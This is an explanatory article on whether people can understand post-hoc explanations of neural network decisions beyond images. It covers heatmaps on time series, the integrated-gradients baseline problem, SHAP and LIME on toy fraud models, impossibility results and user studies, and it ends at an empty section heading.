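# Can People Understand Explanations of Neural Network Decisions Outside Image Tasks?

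## What it means to understand an explanation of a decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Its main subject is the neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI. A network can classify heartbeats, score loan applications or write an essay without producing a readable account of how it reached its output. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining the output afterwards. Much of the early work used photographs, where anyone can look at a highlighted patch and judge whether it makes sense. Hospitals and banks often need explanations for other kinds of data, and it is much less clear that people can follow those.

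The person who has to understand an explanation is the reviewer, who must use it to judge a model's decision. A reviewer might be a cardiologist checking an automated reading of a heart trace or a fraud analyst deciding whether to release a blocked payment.

### Why a network's weights do not read as reasons

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or the voltage at each instant. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's outputs, and so on until the network produces a final number, such as the probability that a payment is fraudulent. An algorithm sets the weights during training by running many examples through the network and adjusting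 each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error.

Anyone with access to the network can inspect every weight, so in one sense nothing is hidden. But take a toy network with two inputs, the size of today's payment $a$ and the customer's usual payment $b$, and two units whose outputs it adds together:

$$\max(0,\ a-b) + \max(0,\ b-a)$$

The weight on $a$ is +1 in the first unit and −1 in the second. Whether a large payment raises or lowers the output depends on $b$, because the network computes the distance between today's payment and the usual one. A reader can work that out for four weights, but networks in practical use often have millions or billions of weights, and most of their units take in mixtures of earlier results that have no name.

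MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, ran on hand-written rules and could list the ones that had contributed to a diagnosis. A trained network has no such list, so researchers construct a substitute called a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training for a model that wasn't designed to be readable. A common kind is the feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Drawn as colour over the input, the scores form a heatmap, or saliency map. Other post-hoc explanations give a rule, or a changed input that would have flipped the decision. Because all of these explanations replace a complicated model with something simpler, they rarely capture the model's reasoning in full, and two methods can disagree about the same decision, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does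 Explanation Correctness Matter?*.

### Faithful, plausible, understood

Faithfulness, which some papers call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

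Understanding is a property of the person reading an explanation. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) proposes defining it by what a person can do: recognise what a piece of information means, or assess, predict, intervene in, explain or design a system. The ability that matters depends on the person's role. When a company uses AI to rank job applicants, a rejected applicant wants to know why their application failed, the hiring manager needs to know how the system uses applicants' information in general, and the developer needs to know how the code does this.

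Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case in which the three do not occur together. A text classifier's explanations highlight random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the outputs with highlighted words and doubt the ones with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve. The explanations look plausible whenever the classifier is right, but they are unfaithful by design, because the highlighted text had nothing to do with the output. The users still know nothing about how the classifier works.

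People can also fail to understand a faithful explanation. Baer and colleagues showed 51 people heatmaps that correctly marked the part of a curve that a simulated AI's decision depended on. On average, they predicted 69% of the decisions correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and only 14 could describe the pattern the AI used.

Plausibility is easy to measure because researchers can ask people. Faithfulness is harder to measure because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, a person who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. So researchers test faithfulness indirectly, for example by deleting the words that a heatmap ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. Every such test relies on an assumption. This one assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of one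 another, which is untrue even of the toy network above. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests can lead to different conclusions on different tasks and models, and validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

Faithfulness is therefore better treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation, so it will differ from the model on some inputs, and no method would meet a strict yes-or-no standard. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking instead whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs. They also think that when a model's makers describe it as readable from the start, that claim needs to be checked.

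### Testing whether someone has understood

Asking people whether they understand an explanation is a weak test. Psychologists have found that people systematically overrate how well they can explain even everyday objects. A better test is to have them make a prediction. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two ways to do this.

In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. The prediction is correct if it matches that output, even when the model is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person must work out how changing the input would change the output. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the person sees an input, an output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change for the model to give a specified different output. Other researchers change the input and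 ask the person to predict the new output. With a loan model, forward simulation means predicting whether it will refuse the next applicant. Counterfactual simulation might mean estimating how far a refused applicant's debts would have to fall before the model approved the loan.

A score on either test means little without a comparison. If a model labels photographs correctly 95% of the time, a person who labels them perfectly will match it 95% of the time without reading any explanations. It is more informative to measure how much better people score than those who saw no explanation. Alternatively, the experimenter can pick a task that nobody has prior knowledge of, as Baer and colleagues did.

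Some researchers now run these tests with AI models in place of human participants. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), predictor models guessed how various language models would behave, with and without the explanations those language models had written of their own answers. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. They therefore contain information about the models' behaviour, though a busy human reader might miss it.

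Doshi-Velez and Kim place such tests in a three-level scheme. In the most demanding level, application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task with the explanation at hand. For example, doctors make diagnoses, and researchers measure whether they catch more errors. An important baseline is how much an explanation written by another human helps. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that keep the essence of the real one. Lay people can do them, which makes the studies cheaper and larger. Forward and counterfactual simulation both belong at this level. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formula as a proxy for an explanation's quality, such as how few features it uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider formulas most appropriate for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated.

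Most papers on explainable AI do not test whether users can follow the explanations. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched titles and abstracts and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 contained wording that suggested a test on people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run one. That figure is probably too low, since the search would miss a paper that mentions its participants only in the main text. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, put the share at one in five.

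Of the 128 existing studies, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some had only two or three experts, and many asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable.

### What images supply for free

Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" and the heatmap highlights the dog's ear. The viewer recognises the ear, knows that dogs have ears like that, and concludes that the network identified the dog by its ear. The heatmap showed only a location, and the viewer added the name of the thing and the reason it matters. That reason may be wrong, because the highlighted pixels contain an outline, a texture and a colour, and the heatmap does not show which of them the network used.

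Familiarity also helps people catch mistakes. One image system, reported in 2017, identified pictures of horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on them. Almost anyone shown a heatmap centred on the tag would see that something was wrong, because they know a tag isn't part of a horse.

On a sensor trace, a heatmap colours a short stretch of the signal. Laypeople have no name for that stretch, and an artefact of the recording equipment may look much like a real signal. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a single heartbeat. A heatmap can mark sample 137 as important, but a cardiologist reads the beat as a sequence of named waves, each with a clinical meaning, and one sample is too small a unit to convey any of those meanings. In other recordings, the feature that matters is not visible in the highlighted stretch. *Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu,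 2024) describes signals in which the network relies on a dominant frequency, which is a property of the whole rhythm. On one sensor dataset, the explanation came down to a few frequencies when drawn by frequency, but was complex and hard to follow when drawn along the time axis. *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations* (Schlegel, 2021) describes heatmaps on such data as "rather hard to interpret even for experts".

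Other kinds of data fall somewhere in between. A highlighted word is at least a word, and a payment record has columns with names.

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue formally that what people can learn from an explanation depends on what they already know about the task. If $f(x)$ is the right answer for an input $x$ and $g(x)$ is the model's answer, the model is wrong wherever $f(x) \neq g(x)$. Most explanations are derived from $g$ alone. People can therefore use them to learn about $g$, but can learn about $f$, or about where the two differ, only if they already have some knowledge of the task. Someone checking a scan for prostate cancer, for example, might know where the prostate lies and that darkness is associated with tumours. On unfamiliar data, then, a reviewer could learn to predict a model perfectly and still be unable to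 tell when it is wrong. Consistent with this, people in the paper's experiments were more likely to agree with the model when they could not use their intuitions about the task.

People's success with explanations of image decisions is a poor guide to their success elsewhere. Baer and colleagues cite an image study in which people often got the answer right even though the heatmap highlighted the wrong place, apparently because they could recognise the picture themselves.

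### How the model got there, and whether it is right

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and psychology offer the field, Miller (2017) distinguishes an explanation of the process from a justification. An explanation of the process describes how a system reached its decision, while a justification gives reasons why the decision is a good one and need not describe how the system reached it. A heatmap centred on the copyright tag would explain very well why the network answered "horse", but it would give no reason to believe that the picture shows a horse.

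*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, credits a 1983 program called XPLAIN as one of the first systems to make the distinction. The review also gives an example of a justification that could persuade users without informing them, which is that the country's best physicians contributed to the system. A doctor who hears this may well adopt the system, but will not learn from it why the system recommended a particular drug for a particular patient.

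Language models make the confusion easier because they write fluent reasons on request. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) explains that a model can give a wrong answer with a faithful account of the reasoning behind it, or a convincing account of factors that played no part. A reviewer can find the mistake in a faithful account of a wrong answer. But people often find these explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong, so a convincing account of irrelevant factors can mislead them.

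*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates epistemic justification, which concerns whether the output is reliable, from moral justification, which concerns matters such as fairness and legitimacy. A lending model could predict defaults accurately and still rely on information that a lender should not use. The usual evidence for reliability is a test on cases with known outcomes, which requires no explanation of any single decision. But the test can mislead when conditions change after training, or when the model relies on something like the copyright tag.

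That is the main argument for wanting an account of the process. Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that some systems don't need one, such as a machine that sorts letters by postal code, because people have studied the problem thoroughly and trust the results. Explanations become necessary when nobody can list in advance everything that could go wrong, such as every way a credit model might discriminate. The reviewer then learns what the model used and has to decide whether using it was sensible. A reviewer can judge the copyright tag at a glance, but judging a heartbeat takes a cardiologist, and there may be nobody yet who can judge a pattern in the blood that no biologist has described.

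## A heatmap on a time series

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a heart trace or a week of temperature readings. Drawing a heatmap on one requires an attribution score for each measurement. Some methods obtain the scores by altering parts of the series and measuring how the network's output changes. Others calculate them from gradients.

### From gradients to colours

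The gradient for a single measurement is how fast the network's output would change if that measurement rose slightly while the others stayed the same. The software that trains networks already computes gradients for the weights, and can compute them for the inputs too.

Take a toy bedside alarm whose only input is the patient's heart rate $x$, in beats per minute:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\ 60 - x)$$

The alarm is silent at a heart rate of 60 or above and grows louder as the rate falls below 60. At a rate of 40, the output is 20. The gradient there is −1, because one more beat per minute would lower the output by one.

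Gradients stop being informative where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises with its input from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so a heatmap of gradients would mark the input as irrelevant, even though it is the only input and the output would be 0 if the input were 0. A heatmap for a heart-rate alarm already at full volume would have the same problem, because a slightly different heart rate would not change the volume.

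Their solution, integrated gradients, begins with a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of a signal. The program moves from the baseline to the actual input in small equal steps, changing all the measurements together, and computes the gradients at each step. It then averages the gradients for each measurement and multiplies the average by the distance that measurement has moved:

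$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output, $x_i$ is the $i$-th measurement, $x'_i$ is its baseline value, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. For the function that levels off, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the input moves by 2, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which accounts for the whole output.

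In practice 20 to 300 steps are usually enough. A developer can check the result, because the attributions must add up to the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the baseline, $F(x) - F(x')$. If they don't, the steps were too coarse.

### The baseline changes the answer

Suppose the bedside alarm goes off at a heart rate of 40 and someone wants to know how much the heart rate contributed. With a baseline of 0, the rate rises by 40 and the gradient is −1 along the whole path, so the attribution is −40. With a baseline of 70, the rate falls by 30. The gradient is 0 for the first third of the path, while the rate is still above 60, and −1 for the rest. The average gradient is −2/3, and multiplying it by −30 gives an attribution of +20.

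| Baseline heart rate | Alarm at baseline | Alarm at 40 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | −40 |
| 70 | 0 | 20 | +20 |

Both rows use the same alarm, patient and method, and the arithmetic is right in both. This alarm is loudest at a heart rate of 0, when the heart has stopped. The heatmap would therefore colour a rate of 40 as evidence against an alarm when comparing it with 0, but 40 is the reason for the alarm when compared with an ordinary resting rate of 70. A nurse would presumably want the second comparison, but couldn't tell from the colour alone which one the software made.

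Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output is close to zero, such as a black image for a photograph. This advice rules out 0 in the alarm example, but it can leave several candidates. For example, a second alarm might add two successive readings and sound when the total falls below 120, with an output of $\max(0,\ 120 - x_1 - x_2)$. If the readings are 40 and 70, the output is 10. The alarm is silent at a baseline of 70 for both readings and at a baseline of 60 for both, but the attributions differ. With the baseline of 70, the first reading gets +10 and the second gets 0. With the baseline of 60, the first gets +20 and the second gets −10.

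Time series rarely have an equivalent of the black image. A flat line on a heart monitor is an alarming signal, and in data rescaled to an average of zero, a row of zeros means "average" rather than "absent". Other explanation methods have the same problem when they need to blank out part of the series. According to Menadjiev and colleagues, existing methods fill the gap with a flat line, noise or an artificial signal with similar frequencies, and this choice often dominates the explanation.

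The theory behind integrated gradients does not settle the matter. Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from properties they thought any attribution should have, and argued that these properties singled it out. Other researchers later found counterexamples to that claim. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions that each single out the method within a class of methods. But every method in that class takes the baseline as given.

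### Heatmaps on series with a planted pattern

Researchers can check whether a heatmap highlights the right part of a time series by making the data themselves. They generate random series, add a pattern that distinguishes one class from the other, train a network to tell the classes apart, and see whether the heatmap highlights the pattern.

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) was an early large test of this kind. It used 70 synthetic datasets, most of which imitated a monitor that records 50 quantities at 50 moments. Heatmaps usually found the right moments but highlighted nearly every quantity at those moments, whether or not it carried the pattern. In a hospital, such a heatmap would show that something at 3 a.m. mattered, but not whether it was blood pressure or oxygen. In many cases the heatmaps did little better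 than a random ranking. Scoring the moments first and then the quantities within them helped somewhat. On one dataset, it raised the score for plain gradients from 0.33 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect.

Ismail and colleagues got accurate heatmaps when they rearranged the data into a single series. Later work was less encouraging, even on single series. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) planted a step, a pulse, a wave or a slope in single series of 150 points. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, integrated gradients scored anywhere from −0.10 to 0.71, depending on the pattern, the network and the class. Steps were especially awkward because the heatmaps seemed to mark the edges, where the level changed, and leave out the plateau between them. The heatmaps may have been wrong, or the network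 may have relied on the edges.

The same study compared these location scores with the deletion test of faithfulness, which overwrites the highest-ranked points on the curve. Correlations between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, although they ought to agree. Location scores were better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of eight datasets, while deletion scores were better for the other class in six of eight. Real data have no planted pattern, so the deletion test is often the only one available.

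Overwriting a point requires choosing a replacement value, which is the baseline problem again. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) suspect that networks learn to associate some replacement values with a particular class. If zeros resemble class A, writing zeros over the important part of a class A series could make the network more confident, even if the heatmap was good. They cite an earlier study that tried 16 ways of overwriting and found that, on most datasets, no more than 60% of the predictions changed.

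Menadjiev and colleagues' scores for integrated gradients show how far this can distort a comparison. They measured how well the ranking of regions by importance matched the network's response when each region was removed. On one set of synthetic series, integrated gradients scored 0.57, the best of all the methods they tried, when they replaced the removed regions with a neutral value. Its score fell to −0.29 when they used a realistic substitute instead. The difference was much smaller on real heartbeats, 0.43 against 0.52, so the synthetic case may be unusually bad.

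The newest benchmark avoids artificial fillers. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, took computer-generated pictures of birds, traced each outline, and recorded the distance from the bird's centre to each point along it. This produced a series of up to 1,251 values, in which a wing or tail is a run of neighbouring points. They removed a wing from the picture, recomputed the series, and measured how much the classifier's output changed, which showed how much the wing mattered. They then compared the heatmaps with those measurements.

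The best of the four methods, which hides random stretches of the series and averages the effects, reached a similarity of 0.52 out of 1. Two of the methods, one of them in both its versions, did no better than chance at telling important points from unimportant ones. Integrated gradients was not among the methods tested on time series. The classifier was mediocre, with an accuracy score of 0.63, but this matters less here because the benchmark measures what the classifier responded to, whether or not its answers were right.

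### An experiment with 200 people

None of these benchmarks involved people reading the heatmaps. In a 2026 experiment, Baer and colleagues tested whether more accurate heatmaps lead to better understanding. They needed to control each heatmap's exact accuracy, which is impossible with a real network because nobody knows the correct explanation. So they invented both the classifier and the data.

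Each curve had 200 points and began as a random walk, a line that wanders up and down by chance. The researchers then added a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, at a random place. The simulated AI labelled every curve with an added peak "Class A" and every curve with an added valley "Class B". The random walk produced bumps and dips of about the same size, so the added one was hard to spot without help.

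The help was a heatmap that highlighted a band of the time series. In the most accurate version, the band lay over the planted peak or valley, with some noise and blurring to make it look like a real method's output. For the other versions, the researchers shifted the band sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place, but kept its colour, width and smoothness the same.

The study recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and randomly assigned each to one level of accuracy. About a third reported a technical background. Participants practised on 20 curves, predicting the AI's label for each before seeing it. They then predicted the labels of 20 more curves without feedback, a task called forward simulation. Half the curves belonged to each class, so guessing would give an accuracy of .5. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought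 the AI used.

| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than with perfect (100%) heatmaps. It barely differed between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a further drop of .10 or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated difference was .066, but the data were compatible with anything from no difference to one more than twice that size.

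Few people in the first group scored near its average of .690. Twenty-three of the 51 scored .8 or higher, which someone guessing would manage about once in 170 attempts, and many of the others were close to chance. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups scored above .75. Moving the band seems to have reduced the number of people who caught on, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Those who caught on did so early, and with perfect heatmaps the group's average was reliably above chance by the seventh practice curve.

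People who predicted well also didn't always know the rule. With perfect heatmaps, 14 people correctly said that the AI used local peaks or valleys, and 12 of them were among the 23 high scorers. Of the other 11 high scorers, nine described a wrong pattern and two described none. Some of these 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, which is plausible because the shapes are abstract. Others may have learned which shapes under the coloured band went with which label, but been wrong about why. One written answer per person isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

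People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to how well they could predict. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55%, although both of those groups predicted at close to chance. Ratings of the explanations correlated modestly with accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect (.28 to .43), but most of those correlations were near zero in the other groups. A reviewer's confidence would therefore be little help in spotting a misleading heatmap.

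The 70% result can't be used as a pass mark for real heatmaps, because Baer and colleagues defined accuracy as the overlap of a single band with a single region. A real heatmap may be patchy, or wrong in ways that shifting a band sideways can't reproduce, and the benchmarks above score heatmaps on quite different scales.

Other features of the design limit the result. The classifier was simulated and always followed its rule, whereas a trained network might not use the pattern that researchers planted. It also made no mistakes, so the study could not test whether a heatmap helps people notice them. Participants struggled even though the rule was about as simple as a rule for a curve can be, which suggests that more complicated networks would be harder to follow. However, the participants were laypeople who typically spent 12 minutes on unfamiliar curves, and an engineer who has watched the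 same sensor for years might do much better.

The study also had no group that saw the curves without heatmaps. It therefore cannot show how much the perfect heatmaps helped, or whether the 55% heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

### Where the network looked and what it found there

Even a perfect heatmap in this experiment showed only a location. The band lay over both peaks and valleys, and its position was unrelated to the class. To predict the class, a participant had to look at the curve under the band and work out which of the curve's properties mattered.

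A highlighted stretch of curve has many properties that could determine its class, including its height, slope, jaggedness and position on the chart. Suppose the first highlighted peak sits on a falling part of the random walk. "Falling means Class A" then fits that curve as well as "a peak means Class A" does, and only more examples can show which rule is right. Participants who got the rule wrong named things like the trend, the amount of variation or the location of the highlighted area. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap and not the curve, saying for instance that the AI "focused on the hot areas".

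More accurate scores would not remove this difficulty, because an attribution is one number per measurement, while a rule usually concerns how measurements combine. Suppose one network averages two readings, outputting $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, and another multiplies them, outputting $x_1 x_2$. If both readings are 1 and the baseline is 0, each network outputs 1, and integrated gradients gives each reading an attribution of 0.5. The two heatmaps are identical, and both are correct. But if the second reading falls to 0, the first network's output drops to 0.5 and the second's to 0. Someone who had seen only the heatmaps could not have predicted this difference. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that they had not addressed interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses.

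The missing part can be supplied in words. For a master's thesis, *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, Pourghasem (2025) used language models to turn attribution scores into sentences, including scores for a network that recognised people's activities from sensor readings. Pourghasem had to give the language models the moments with the highest scores. On the real sensor data, their output also included made-up details drawn from general knowledge about such sensors, until Pourghasem rewrote the instructions. In a survey, most participants found the combination of text and a heatmap most helpful. This finding is based on ratings, which were a poor guide to whether people could predict anything in the experiment by Baer and colleagues.

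Another approach, proposed by Menadjiev and colleagues, is to divide a heartbeat into the waves that cardiologists already recognise and score each one. The method can divide a wave's score further among properties such as height and width, which begins to show what the network found. It also scores facts about the patient on the same scale. They applied it to a network that detects thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, which cardiologists identify mainly from the height of the large central spike. Across 40 cases, the patient's age had a higher average score than any part of the trace, and it ranked first in 62.5% of them. Age is a legitimate consideration because the normal range for the spike changes over a lifetime, but a heatmap drawn on the trace cannot show it.

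The approach requires someone to mark the waves first. When software found the regions instead, the faithfulness score on one set of heartbeats fell from 0.83 to 0.50. Menadjiev and colleagues have not yet tested whether the explanations are useful to cardiologists, but they plan to do a user study next.

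## Fraud and credit decisions explained by feature scores

Payments and loan applications are easier to discuss than heart traces because their data comes in tables with named columns. An analyst who reads that a changed delivery address raised a payment's fraud score can think of reasons why the change might matter. A common explanation for such a decision is a short list of features with a score for each. Like a heatmap, the list doesn't show how the model combined the features.

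### LIME and Shapley values

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates a complicated model near one case with a simple formula. It makes thousands of altered copies of a payment and runs the model on each. It then fits a formula that multiplies each feature by a number, called the feature score, and adds up the results. The fit gives more weight to copies that most resemble the original payment. Because LIME alters the copies at random, two runs can produce different scores.

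Shapley values come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. For a fraud model, the players are the features. The winnings are the difference between the model's output for this payment and its output when it has no information about the payment. Suppose the program reveals the features to the model one at a time and records how much each changes the output. The size of the change can depend on what the model already knows, so the method averages over every possible order:

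$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is a group of features already given to the model, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it is given only those. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

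SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known way of applying Shapley values to models. A model with 111 features has more than $10^{33}$ possible groups of features, so programs use approximations or, for some kinds of model, mathematical shortcuts. Most models can't run with features missing, so SHAP usually computes $v(S)$ by filling the gaps with values from other records. The choice of records affects the scores, just as the choice of baseline affects a heatmap.

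### Two fraud models with the same scores

Suppose a bank looks for two warning signs, a new device and a new delivery address. Two models turn them into a risk score:

| Signs present | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| New device only | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| New address only | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Model A raises the risk only when both signs are present. Model B adds 0.4 for each sign. A payment with both signs gets a risk of 0.9 from either model.

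The Shapley value of the new device is the average change in risk from adding it first and adding it second, starting with neither sign. In Model A, adding the device first changes nothing, while adding it second raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.9. The average of 0 and 0.8 is 0.4, and the same calculation gives 0.4 for the address. In Model B, each sign adds 0.4 in either order. Both explanations therefore give each sign a score of 0.4.

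Now suppose the customer proves that the device isn't new. Model A's risk falls to 0.1, but Model B's falls only to 0.5. An analyst who had seen only the feature scores could not have known which result to expect, even though the scores were correct.

LIME's scores depend on its settings. If it weights all four combinations of signs equally, it also gives each sign 0.4 in both models. If it gives a copy with one sign missing half the weight of the original, and a copy with both missing a quarter, the scores rise to about 0.53 for Model A and stay at 0.4 for Model B. The scores then differ between the models, but a reader can't tell from 0.53 that the signs in Model A matter only in combination.

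One way to supply the missing information is to score groups of features. In Model A, the pair of signs would get 0.8 and each sign alone would get 0. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions, and that scores for groups can avoid the problem. Choosing the groups is hard, since 111 features already form 6,105 pairs.

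### When scores are no better than guessing

Feature scores can mislead even when there is only one feature. Suppose a model's risk score depends only on the amount of a payment, and is 0.1 for \$0 and 0.5 for \$200. When explaining the difference between these two payments, any method whose scores add up to that difference must give the amount a score of +0.4. The score is the same whether the risk rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 or climbs to 0.7 at \$100 and then falls to 0.5 at \$200. But a payment of \$190 would get a lower risk score than one of \$200 in the first case and a higher one in the second.

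Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the models are flexible enough to change direction in many places, as neural networks easily are.

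Suppose someone uses the scores to answer a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near a particular case, such as whether a slightly smaller payment would look less risky. Sensitivity is their chance of being right when the answer is yes, and specificity is their chance of being right when it is no, each measured on whichever models are hardest for them. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, a total of 1. Always answering yes gives 1 and 0, which is the same total. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that nobody who relies on the scores alone can guarantee a better one:

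$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A flexible model can behave in almost any way near the case and compensate elsewhere, so that the scores stay the same.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often real models mislead people. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on tabular data, and the methods often did little better than guessing there too.

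The theorem doesn't cover every case. In a model that is a weighted sum, a feature has the same effect everywhere, so its score does show what a small change would do. The gradient, which isn't complete in the theorem's sense, correctly describes the effect of a tiny change but may be wrong about a larger one. LIME's scores don't have to add up either, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but they could still be wrong. The most direct solution is to run the model again. To learn whether a \$190 payment would look less risky, the bank can enter that amount. This requires access to the model and a precise question, and a question about many features at once can take many runs.

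### Different methods, different lists

A reviewer may also get different explanations from different methods. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and eight models. The methods often gave conflicting explanations, and people who used them at work had no principled way to decide which to believe.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) found large differences between explanation methods applied to a fraud-detection system. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest scores, out of 111. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees, had about three of the six in common. Across all the payments, TreeInterpreter's explanations included 107 different features and LIME's only 34. One feature appeared in almost 90%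 of LIME's explanations.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. LIME approximates how the output varies around a case, while Shapley values divide the output's difference from a starting point among the features. For Model A, LIME's 0.53 and the Shapley value of 0.4 are both correct, but they measure different things. An analyst who sees only "new device" and a number is unlikely to know which one the number measures.

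Developers can train a network so that explanation methods disagree less about its decisions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains networks for both accuracy and agreement between explanation methods, and lets the developer choose how much weight to give agreement. Reviewers would then get more consistent lists, although two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### How people read the scores

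Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 university students to think aloud while predicting a model's decisions about wine quality, forest types or people's incomes. Each case had five features, and the model was either a neural network or a collection of decision trees. In some sessions, the students saw scores as coloured bars pointing towards one label or the other, while in others they saw only how important each feature was.

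Every student who saw the coloured bars ended up adding the bars on each side and picking the label with the larger total. This works because the scores are designed to add up, at least roughly, to the model's output. But it requires no knowledge of the features, so a person could predict the labels equally well without the feature names. High accuracy with the bars on screen is therefore weak evidence of understanding.

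The two fraud models show where this strategy would fail. Adding the bars to the starting risk of 0.1 correctly gives 0.9 for both models. Without the new device, the same method gives 0.5 for both, which is wrong for Model A. A counterfactual simulation test could catch that mistake, but Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested only forward simulation.

A follow-up online study tested 335 people, after excluding another 165 who failed questions about how to read the display. Participants practised on ten cases per session and then predicted more, with and without explanations. Those who had practised with explanations generally did better than people who had never seen any, even after the explanations were removed, so they had learned something about the model. The pattern varied between datasets.

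The researchers inferred people's strategies by checking which of several simulated strategies best matched their answers. Once the coloured bars disappeared, 32% to 65% of sessions, depending on the dataset, still fitted a strategy of estimating each feature's effect from memory and adding up the effects. In the rest, people appeared to rely on a few features that they thought mattered in general. People's strategies varied more when the scores had no direction. In 22% to 35% of those sessions, people seemed to ignore the explanation, and in 3% to 7% they looked for patterns in the importance scores while ignoring the features' values. Across the whole study, about one participant in seven gave answers that looked most like random guessing.

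### Two experiments with fraud analysts

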